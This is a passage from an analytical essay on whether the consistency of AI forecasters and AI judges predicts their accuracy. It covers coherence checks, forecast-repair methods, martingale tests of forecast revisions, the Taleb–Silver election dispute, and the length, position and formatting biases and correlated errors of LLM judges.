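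The result reverses when the evaluator cares about single events. Jev is then more accurate than Kev, and ranking the four systems by the gap between an event and its opposite matches their order of accuracy exactly. But the gap between the two question forms puts Kev first and Jev third, and its rank correlation with the error on single events is −0.6. The correlation therefore ranges from −0.6 to 1, depending on which check and which kind of accuracy one picks from this table. With only four systems, a perfect match would happen by luck one time in 24, so each correlation is weak evidence on its own. Together they give good reason to doubt that consistency in general predicts accuracy in general.

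Kev's results can be explained by its tendency to say yes. When it answered yes-or-no questions about an event and its opposite, its probabilities added up to more than 1 in all 1,000 cases, and to 1.51 on average. This tendency does much less harm when Kev spreads its probability over a list of categories, because the total is always 1. Evaluators should therefore probably use a consistency check on yes-or-no questions to predict accuracy only on questions of that form.

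Agreement between answers to the two question forms was especially misleading for Kev. Its two answers were nearly the same but usually both far from the correct probability, so the difference between them revealed only 11% of its error, compared with 52% for Jev.

These four systems are not good forecasters, and the cases are closer to arithmetic exercises than to forecasting. The accuracy ranking also depends on the type of case. Over all categories, Kev and Jev each had the lower error in four of the eight types, and for one type Kev's error was more than twice Jev's. The study shows that consistency can mislead an evaluator even with 1,000 cases and exact measurements, but because of these limits it can't show how often that happens when evaluators compare frontier models on world events.

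*Beyond Calibration* found that Jev was more coherent than Qwen3.8-27B and also chose the reference answer more often, in 63.8% of cases against 56.3%. Even this agreement between consistency and accuracy calls for caution, because Qwen3.8-27B's coherence depended heavily on how the researchers obtained its probabilities, though the model itself was the same. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.293 on average when the researchers took them from the model's chances of starting its answer with "yes" or "no", but by only 0.122 when they asked the model to write them down.

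### What could produce the correlation

Suppose the correct probability of an event is q. A forecaster gives the event a probability of q + u + e₁ and its opposite a probability of 1 − q − u + e₂. Here u is a misjudgment of the world, which affects both answers equally. The other two errors, e₁ and e₂, are independent of each other, average zero and have variance v. Then

expected squared gap = 2v
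expected Brier score = u² + v + q(1 − q)

The gap is how far the sum of the two probabilities is from 1. It depends only on v, because the misjudgment cancels when the evaluator adds the two answers. For example, a forecaster with u = 0.05 and v = 0.02 has an expected squared gap of 0.04 and loses 0.0225 in accuracy. Another, with u = 0.2 and v = 0.005, has an expected squared gap a quarter as large (0.01) but loses twice as much accuracy (0.045).

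Consistency will therefore track accuracy across a group of forecasters if their misjudgments are about the same size, or if the forecasters with smaller misjudgments also have smaller separate errors. The second condition probably holds when the group includes both weak and strong models. A more capable model knows more about the world and is also less likely to misread a question, for example by missing a "not", so general ability improves both scores even if neither affects the other.

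Paleka and colleagues raise this possibility, and theirs is the only one of the three groups to compare consistency with a measure of general ability. They used the error rate on college-level questions from MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge. It correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly, at 0.62 to 0.85 on the site questions and 0.49 to 0.66 on the news questions. So consistency seems to carry some information about forecasting that an exam score doesn't. But with about 16 forecasters, the difference between 0.38 and 0.49 is far too small to be meaningful, and MMLU is a rough measure of ability. A better test would compare the consistency of models that are equally capable in other respects.

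Accuracy can also change without consistency changing. Paleka and colleagues note that a strong model can have a worse Brier score than a weak one if its training data ends earlier, because it has seen less of the recent news. Its forecasts may be just as consistent as they would have been with that news, in which case an evaluator who relied on consistency would miss the disadvantage.

There are also fewer independent comparisons than models. Ten of Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. If all the models were independent, the 95% range for the correlation would be about 0.75 to 0.97 for Andrews and Sarkar's models and about 0.4 to 0.97 for FutureSearch's nine agents. The real uncertainty is larger because models from one company probably share training data and methods.

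Comparing a model's answers to different questions can rule out general ability as the explanation. Chen and Li kept the half of the cases in which a system's two answers were closest, and measured the losses from its decisions. For Jev and the assistant version of Qwen3.5-4B, losses were lower on these cases than on a random half. But keeping the cases in which the system was most confident worked at least as well for every system except Jev. This is some evidence that inconsistency can help identify a model's weaker answers, although often no better than the model's own confidence does.

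Training a model to forecast more accurately can apparently make it more consistent too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 forecasting questions made from news articles and rewarded it only for accurate answers and well-judged probabilities. The model's forecasts became more consistent overall, though they got worse on some consistency checks. This result doesn't show that training a model to be more consistent would make it more accurate.

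### Does repairing the forecasts help?

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve forecasts directly with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates related ones, and asks a base model for the probabilities of them all. It then adjusts these probabilities to the consistent set that an ideal bettor would trade towards, and returns the adjusted probability for the original question.

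This doesn't automatically make the program consistent. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster answers the original question by combining 0.5 and 0.6, which gives about 0.55. It answers the first paraphrase by combining 0.6 and 0.7, which gives about 0.65. The two answers are still 0.10 apart. Applying the program to its own output narrows such gaps, but for a pair of questions each extra round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take 16 forecasts.

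With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, the program became more consistent on the checks it used for repairs, most on Negation and least on ExpEvidence. It did not reliably improve on the other checks or in forecast accuracy.

The dominance theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the total score on all the questions in a set, whereas Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy on the original questions alone. For an event and its opposite, the repair roughly averages the original forecast with the one implied by the answer to the reversed question. If the two forecasts have independent errors with variances v₁ and v₂, the error of their average has variance (v₁ + v₂)/4, which is lower than v₁ only if v₂ is less than 3v₁. If a model is much less accurate on the reversed question, averaging will therefore make its original forecast worse. Averaging also can't remove an error that both forecasts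 share.

There is some evidence that models find reversed questions harder. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on their original questions and 0.176 on the reversed versions, whereas a coherent forecaster would have had the same score on both.

FutureSearch had more success. Its reviewer's revisions lowered the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 for Opus 5 and 0.0031 for Sonnet 5. The improvement was statistically significant for four agents: Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two built on GPT-5.5. The other five improvements could have been luck. The gains are small partly because the reviewer left many forecasts unchanged. On those it did change, the average improvement was 0.0048. An improvement of 0.003 is about the difference between second and fourth place on FutureSearch's leaderboard, so it could matter to someone choosing between agents.

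The less consistent agents also gained more. The rank correlation between how far the reviewer moved an agent's forecasts and how much its accuracy improved was about 0.8. FutureSearch concludes that developers can immediately improve an agent that is accurate but inconsistent. That seems reasonable for the agents at the bottom of its ranking, although nine agents are too few to predict how much any other agent would gain.

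FutureSearch's repair probably worked where ArbitrageForecaster's didn't because FutureSearch's reviewer could use more than logic. Logic alone doesn't show which of two conflicting forecasts is wrong, so ArbitrageForecaster has to compromise between them. A reviewer that knows something about the subject can decide which forecast is more plausible and change the other. It can also notice errors that don't violate any logical rule.

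Yuan and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. They had GPT-5.1 forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, all published after its training data ended, along with an average of about six related questions for each. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts, giving it GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning for all the related questions. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. They compared this model with versions that lacked one of these ingredients and with simpler ways of revising the forecasts. In the table, violations are cases where probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, and negative numbers are improvements.

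| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained reviser, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained reviser, ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Trained reviser, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 as reviser, with the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% |
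| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every consistency violation were among the worst for accuracy. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while telling GPT-5.1 to reconcile its numbers made the score 4% worse. Without the reasoning behind each forecast, GPT-5.1 apparently often changed the wrong number.

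Without the reasoning, the trained reviser was about as consistent but lost most of its gain in accuracy. The reviser therefore probably did not mainly learn a statistical correction, such as lowering every forecast a little, because it could have learned that from the probabilities alone.

Removing the reward for consistency had the opposite effect, leaving the reviser much less consistent but just as accurate. The difference between 9.3% and 9.7% is well within what chance could produce. Even without that reward, the reviser eliminated about half of the violations. Yuan and colleagues emphasize that only the full method greatly improves both consistency and accuracy, which is valuable to a client who needs forecasts that are consistent with each other. For a developer who cares only about accuracy, the experiment provides no reason to reward consistency.

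Yuan and colleagues' reviser did almost as well when given ten answers to one question as when given answers to related questions, so most of its gain may have come from re-examining the evidence rather than from resolving contradictions. The same may be true of FutureSearch's reviewer, which also re-examines every forecast it changes. To find out how much of the improvement comes from consistency, FutureSearch would have to compare its reviewer with one that is given each forecast alone.

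Training a model to reason coherently might work better than correcting its answers afterwards. Andrews describes a 2026 study in which Qiu and colleagues trained models on worked examples of Bayesian reasoning, which means updating probabilities as evidence arrives. The models improved, including on new kinds of task. ArbitrageForecaster's corrections didn't carry over even to other consistency checks, perhaps because they changed the numbers without changing how the model arrived at them.

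## Should a forecast stay stable over time?

A forecast should change as much as new information justifies. A rational forecaster can expect its forecast to change, but not to rise or fall on average. If it says 60% today and expects to say 70% next week, it already has reason to think the event is more likely than 60%, and should raise its forecast now.

### Why the average change should be zero

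Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If pₜ is the forecast on day t, then

average of pₜ₊₁, given everything the forecaster knows on day t = pₜ

The rule follows from the law of total probability. Suppose tomorrow's poll has a 40% chance of being good for a candidate, which would raise her chance of winning to 75%, and a 60% chance of being bad, which would lower her chance to 50%. Today's forecast has to be 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60%.

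In this example the forecast will probably fall, but the less likely rise would be larger, so the average change is zero. This imbalance can produce long runs in one direction. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. If he has 100 days left and a 0.7% chance of a gaffe each day, his chance of winning is about 50%. Each day without a gaffe raises it by a fraction of a percentage point, while a gaffe cuts it to zero. If he finishes the campaign without one, the forecast will have risen 100 times in a row without any mistake by the forecaster. Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline often produce the opposite pattern, a slow decline as time runs out.

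Drift is a fault when the average change isn't zero. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares an official US forecast with prices on the betting site Kalshi, and reports that the official forecast moved towards the market about four times as far as the market moved towards the forecast. Anyone watching the market could therefore predict the direction of the official revisions. This doesn't prove that the forecasters misused their own data, because the martingale property only requires that revisions be unpredictable from what the forecaster knows, and the market prices may have reflected information the forecasters didn't have.

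### How much a forecast should move

A forecast can also swing too much, without drifting in one direction overall. To measure this, Augenblick and Rabin add up the squared changes in a forecast and compare the total with the fall in uncertainty:

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²
uncertainty = p(1 − p)

They prove that for a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a single change, the difference between the two is

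(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² − [pₜ(1 − pₜ) − pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)] = (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

The forecaster already knows the first factor on day t, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so the difference averages zero. Since p(1 − p) is also the Brier score an honest forecaster expects, the identity means that justified movement improves the expected Brier score by the same amount.

A forecast that starts at 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.25, which falls to zero when the question resolves. Its expected total movement is therefore 0.25, no matter how the news arrives.

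| How the news arrives | What happens | Chance | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.5 to 0 or 1 | 100% | 0.25 |
| A hint, then the result | The result confirms the hint (such as 0.5, 0.75, 1) | 75% | 0.125 |
| A hint, then the result | The result contradicts the hint (such as 0.5, 0.75, 0) | 25% | 0.625 |
| 100 days of possible gaffes | No gaffe | 50% | 0.003 |
| 100 days of possible gaffes | A gaffe | 50% | 0.497 on average |

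Now take a forecast that goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 before the event happens. Its movement is

0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.49

That is about twice the expected total. The first four changes contributed 0.33 but reduced uncertainty by only 0.01. A rational forecaster who receives conflicting news will sometimes produce this path, even though it looks like the forecaster is changing its mind for no reason. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 will have a total above about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and they suspect that the true cutoff is near 1.31. A low total never proves a fault, since the politician's forecast has a 50% chance of moving by only 0.003.

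An average over many questions is much more informative, because lucky and unlucky paths offset each other. For 200 independent questions starting at 0.5, the expected total movement is 50, and Augenblick and Rabin's deliberately cautious limits for a rational forecaster are 14.6 and 85.4. A forecaster averaging 0.49 per question would total 98, which is too much, while one averaging 0.05 would total 10, which is too little because it became certain without enough surprises. The questions must be independent, unlike forecasts for 50 states in one election, which mostly respond to the same news.

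Overreacting to news tends to produce too much movement, and underreacting too little, so an evaluator who prefers the steadier forecaster will sometimes pick the one that ignores evidence. The movement test also misses some of these forecasters. A forecaster that stays at 50% until the day a question resolves has a total movement of exactly 0.25 and passes perfectly.

### How people revise their forecasts

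Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 people forecasting 291 geopolitical events. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. The tendency was fairly stable. Among people who made many forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

An algorithm from the baseball site FanGraphs had the opposite fault, with forecasts that moved about 7% too little over 11,753 games. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once the researchers removed very small trades. People forecasting their own wages did much worse. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that the movement in these forecasts was 518% of the fall in uncertainty, and their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

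Good forecasters change their minds often, but in small steps. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) studied over 400,000 forecasts from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while less skilled ones made rare, large revisions or restated their first answer. That could be because people who follow the news closely both update more and know more. According to an article in Scientific American, the researchers also gave a random half of the participants an hour of training in prediction, and those participants then made smaller, more frequent updates and became more accurate. But the training may have improved accuracy in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the smaller updates caused the improvement.

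The same person can also overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in market data that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. Advice to be steadier would reduce the first error but worsen the second.

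### Predictable changes in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes within a model's written reasoning. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, rated how strongly the text favored an answer at each step, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

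They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. With a slope of 0.037, beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 move about 0.02 further apart at each step, which can add up over a long answer. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, but none differed clearly from zero.

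On forecasting questions, larger slopes in either direction went with worse Brier scores, but He et al. didn't find this link for conference papers. They describe entrenchment as a cause of the inaccuracy, but they compared different set-ups, so something else about the set-ups could explain both the entrenchment and the inaccuracy. Many of the models were no better at forecasting than a constant 50%, so the result may not hold for today's much stronger forecasters.

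The score can also miss predictable changes. If a model lowered every belief by five points, its updates would be completely predictable, but the slope would be zero. And a positive slope doesn't show whether the final belief is too confident or the initial one wasn't confident enough.

Other studies disagree about whether models revise too much or too little. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) showed Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, 40 past values of a series and asked it to forecast later ones. When the model raised its forecast, the actual values tended to be lower than forecast, a sign of overreaction. The pattern appeared in all six conditions and was strongest when shocks to the series faded quickly.

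Models may underreact to news, however. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared models' revisions after a news item with those of human forecasters. If a credible rumor moved the crowd from 55% to 70%, for example, a model should have moved similarly. The study concluded that models' updates tend to be too small, but *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the study's main results don't directly compare the size of the models' revisions with the crowd's. The crowd may also be wrong, so the comparison partly measures agreement with other forecasters.

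Larger models may handle evidence better. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 2025 study by Imran and colleagues in which the coherence of models' updates had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of their size. But additional news can make forecasts less accurate, a problem *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) examines. One of the paper's prompts includes a warning that news coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen.

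Random variation between repeated runs also looks like a change of mind. If each day's answer has independent noise with variance v, the noise adds about 2v to each squared change. If a model's forecast is randomly 45% or 55% every day for 50 days without any news, the noise adds about 0.25 to its movement, as much as a question starting at 50% should produce by the time it resolves. Averaging five independent answers a day would reduce this to 0.05. Replacing the model with a new version can also cause a jump without news, which a developer can measure by giving both versions the same articles on the same day.

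### Taleb, Silver and the 2016 election

The best-known dispute about unstable forecasts concerns the 2016 US presidential election. Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at between 55% and 85% over the last five months of the campaign. According to Nautilus, the writer and former options trader Nassim Taleb complained that Silver's probabilities fluctuated too much.

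*Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) argues that a forecast should behave like the price of an option that pays out if the candidate wins. If it doesn't, a trader can profit by buying the option from the forecaster when the probability is predictably low and selling it back when the probability is predictably high. Taleb also argues that the more uncertain an election is, the closer the forecast should stay to 50% and the less it should move.

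An example shows why this seems right. Suppose a candidate needs 50% of the vote, and the forecaster expects her to get 52%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Under a normal curve, her chance of winning is 84%. If her expected vote falls to 51%, her chance drops to 69%. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the same fall would lower her chance only from 69% to 60%.

But Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, objected that if public opinion is more volatile, the polls will also move more. If they move twice as far, from 54% to 52%, the candidate with the 4-point standard deviation also drops from 84% to 69%, so the two effects cancel. Clayton showed that if support follows a random walk from a tie, the forecast halfway through the campaign is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, whatever the volatility. A rational forecast at that point would therefore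 be below 25% or above 75% half the time.

FiveThirtyEight's range also doesn't fail the movement test. Suppose its forecast had jumped across the full range three times to reach 85%, then fallen to 65% before Clinton lost. Its total movement would have been about 0.73, well below even the lower cutoff of 1.31.

Clayton's argument doesn't prove that FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were rational, though, because it assumes that a forecaster updates consistently by the rules of probability. In *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman says that FiveThirtyEight clearly wasn't using such a method, so nobody should expect its forecasts to be a martingale. He adds that polls tend to return towards earlier levels. Others can therefore expect a forecaster who takes a temporary surge at face value to reverse that revision later.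 A poll-based forecast can also lag behind a major news event until new polls reflect it.

In *All roads lead to quantitative finance* (2019), reprinted in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb and his colleague Dhruv Madeka rejected Clayton's description of the paper as a criticism of FiveThirtyEight. They wrote that the problem was abrupt changes over short periods, rather than a move from 55% to 85% over five months. This complaint is more defensible, but important news can justify an abrupt change, so critics would have to show that the news didn't justify it.

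Taleb is right that forecasts should be martingales, and that treating current polls as more settled than they are makes forecasts swing too much. But large swings don't prove that a forecaster is irrational, and one election isn't enough to show whether Silver's swings were too large. Taleb also criticized forecasters who gave Donald Trump a chance of 3% or less, and Silver was much closer to Taleb's position on that point. Two days before the vote, Fortune (2016) reported that FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 64.9% chance of winning and HuffPost gave her 98%. Clinton lost, so the squared errors of these forecasts were 0.42 and 0.96.

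Taleb's advice is also hard to follow. In *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* (2023), Gelman notes that keeping the chance of winning stable requires a nearly constant forecast of the vote. If that forecast might start far from the truth, the initial uncertainty has to be very large, and it's unclear how large is reasonable.

### Scoring every day of a question's life

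An evaluator can reward well-timed revisions by calculating the Brier score of each day's forecast and averaging the scores over the life of the question. This doesn't require measuring how much the forecast moves. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days. The evidence supports a forecast of 50% for the first 20 days and 90% afterwards, and the event happens.

| Forecaster | Average daily Brier score |
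|---|---|
| Moves to 90% after 20 days | 0.058 |
| Alternates between 80% and 100% after 20 days | 0.066 |
| Moves to 90% after 80 days | 0.202 |
| Stays at 50% throughout | 0.250 |

The steadiest forecaster in the table has the worst score. The daily average rewards being right early and penalizes both needless swings and slow updates. If the evaluator scored only the last day, the forecaster who waited 80 days would tie with the one who updated promptly.

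An average of daily Brier scores with fixed weights is still strictly proper. Adding a penalty for changing the forecast could give a forecaster a reason to hold back an honest revision.

However, the weights must not depend on the outcome. A question about whether something will happen by December may close early if the event happens, which leaves fewer days to average and makes each day count for more. Suppose today's forecast will count twice as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets its best expected score by reporting about 18%. The evaluator can remove this incentive by always dividing by the planned number of days and recording an error of zero for each day after the event.

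## When an AI acts as a judge, is a steady verdict a correct one?

A steady verdict is not necessarily correct. An AI judge may give the same verdict every time because it recognizes the better answer, or because it follows a bad rule, such as always preferring the longer one. Judges tend to be more accurate if their verdicts don't depend on the order of the answers, but not if they merely repeat themselves.

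Developers use judges to compare models, filter answers and supply the reward in training. A judge may give one answer a score, such as 7 out of 10, or choose the better of two answers. Most judges are language models that write a short explanation and then a verdict. Others, such as Jev and Kev, are decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text.

### What counts as a correct verdict

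JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark, contains 350 pairs of answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled for verified correctness rather than taste. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on it. GPT-4o, released in 2024, picked the correct answer 66.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, did so 96.4% of the time.

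For open-ended questions, evaluators usually compare a judge's verdicts with people's, but people disagree with each other. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite agreement rates of only 66% and 63% in two well-known sets of human preferences. They also asked 20 graduate students to compare pairs of answers, with different students seeing each pair in opposite orders. The students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of varying ability, and on 33.2% when one model had written them all. A judge that agrees with a given person 70% of the time may therefore do about as well as another person would.

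Agreement figures also depend on how evaluators count ties. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human experts on 84.9% of comparisons in MT-Bench, an older benchmark of preferences. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement, was only 0.511. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Most of the gap between the 84.9% agreement and the reported kappa probably arises because the 84.9% leaves out the pairs that people called ties. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of about a third, but with that much chance agreement, 84.9% would still give a kappa of about 0.77.

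### Tests that need no correct answers

| Test | What the evaluator changes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | The judge picks A, then B |
| Swap | The order of the two answers | The judge picks whichever comes first |
| Rewording | The wording of the instructions | The judge picks A under one prompt and B under an equivalent one |
| Transitivity | Which answers are paired | A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A |
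| Score against comparison | The form of the verdict | The judge scores A higher but picks B in a direct comparison |

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that if one answer really is better, a judge that fails the swap test has made an error, because exactly one of its two opposite verdicts is wrong. Its average error rate must therefore be at least half the rate at which its verdicts flip, just as conflicting forecasts set a minimum on average error. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers swapped places, which implies an error rate of at least 19%. Its measured error rate was 32.4%. The swap test can't detect the errors above the 19% minimum, because the judge makes them in both orders.

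Passing the tests proves much less. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer. Swapping the answers, repeating the question or rewording the instructions doesn't change which answer is longer. The judge never produces a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C. If it also scores answers by word count, its scores will match its comparisons. This judge passes every test in the table but will choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one.

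A reward model, which scores answers during training, can pass two consistency tests by design. It usually scores each answer separately, and the higher score wins, so the order of the answers can't matter and the model can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, however bad the scores are. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models for accuracy instead. Its results predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but high accuracy on the benchmark doesn't guarantee that training with the model will go well.

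Real judges have preferences like this. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, people rated some pairs of answers as ties. When judges didn't call these pairs ties, they picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The newest judges may have the opposite preference. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) padded the better of two answers with extra words, and all five of the 2026 language models it tested became biased against the padded answer. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would also pass the consistency tests.

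Formatting can have a similar effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred an answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs of answers.

### Bias and noise in a judge's scores

Suppose two judges score essays out of 100, and an evaluator knows the correct scores. Judge A's scores are 5 points too high on average and vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2. Judge B's are 1 point too high on average and vary with a standard deviation of 5. As with forecasts, the expected squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared.

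| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 5 | 1 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 2 | 5 |
| Squared error, one run | 25 + 4 = 29 | 1 + 25 = 26 |
| Squared error, average of nine independent runs | 25 + 4/9 ≈ 25.4 | 1 + 25/9 ≈ 3.8 |

Judge A looks much steadier, but Judge B is slightly more accurate on a single run and far more accurate when scores are averaged over several runs. An evaluator who chose between them for steadiness would pick the less accurate one.

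However, this depends on what the scores are for. If Judge A adds exactly 5 points to every essay, the bias cancels when someone compares two essays, and a single run of Judge A ranks them more reliably than a single run of Judge B. Someone with a few verified scores could also estimate the bias and subtract it. A preference for long essays is harder to remove, because it raises some scores more than others.

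*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a similar contrast between two small models used as judges. Each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores were on average 23 points above the average of nine human raters. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score all three times for 92.3% of the answers, and its scores were on average 9.5 points above the human average.

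Subtracting each judge's average bias wouldn't solve the problem, because their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human ratings. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain these low correlations, since the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The judges are old, small models, so the study is weak evidence about the best current ones.

### The insurance noise audit

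Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe the best-known human example in their 2021 book *Noise*. A large insurance company asked many of its underwriters, who set premiums, to price the same realistic cases. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman recalls that when he asked the company's executives how much two randomly chosen underwriters would differ, the executives expected about 10%.

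According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policies and 43% between claims adjusters valuing the same claims. These are percentages of the two figures' average, so at 55% one underwriter might charge $8,000 and another $14,000. The executives' estimate of 10% was not unusual, as 828 senior executives across various industries gave the same median estimate.

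A noise audit doesn't require anyone to know the right premium, so a company can run one immediately. But if every underwriter had charged the same ruinously low premium, the audit would have found no noise. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise daniel kahneman* (2019), Kahneman said that combining 12 underwriters' assessments would eliminate the noise and leave the bias, though strictly speaking, averaging would only reduce the noise.

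Few insurers would pay 12 underwriters to price every policy, but repeated AI verdicts are much cheaper. Lukassen and colleagues paid $2.59 for a thousand verdicts from GPT-6.1 Sol.

### When more verdicts add little

Averaging works this well only if the errors are independent. If the errors of any two of k verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the k verdicts are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If Judge B's errors had a correlation of 0.5 from run to run, nine runs would be worth 1.8, and averaging them would reduce the squared error to 14.9 instead of 3.8.

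Repeated runs of a single model can give identical verdicts, so averaging them changes nothing. Five of the eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave the same verdict every time they repeated a comparison of answers to user questions.

A panel of different models provides less evidence than the same number of independent judges would, because the models' errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) formed ten judges from five open-weight models and two prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Individually, they were right 92%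 of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent but doesn't necessarily improve its verdicts. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time. A panel can also repeat errors that another judge makes with high confidence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model gave 84 wrong answers with high confidence, and the median score of three language models matched 73 of them.

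Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make a judge's verdict less accurate. If a judge picks the better of two answers in 60% of independent runs, the majority of nine runs will be right about 73% of the time, but that falls to about 27% if the judge picks the better answer in only 40% of runs. Adding runs makes the majority more likely to match the answer the judge usually picks, whether or not that answer is right.

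*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. Matching the 50-run majority verdict with 95% probability took 11 runs on average. But rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, and no number of runs with the original prompt would have revealed this.

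These flip rates probably exaggerate the harm. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which the models scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so many flips were between about equally good answers. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some flips may reflect a preference for one position rather than chance.

### Do steadier judges give better verdicts?

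The strongest evidence that consistency correlates with accuracy comes from Feng and colleagues. They gave 13 judges 650 questions with six answers each, and asked for a verdict on every pair of answers in both orders. They measured the share of pairs on which the verdict depended on the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of the six answers.

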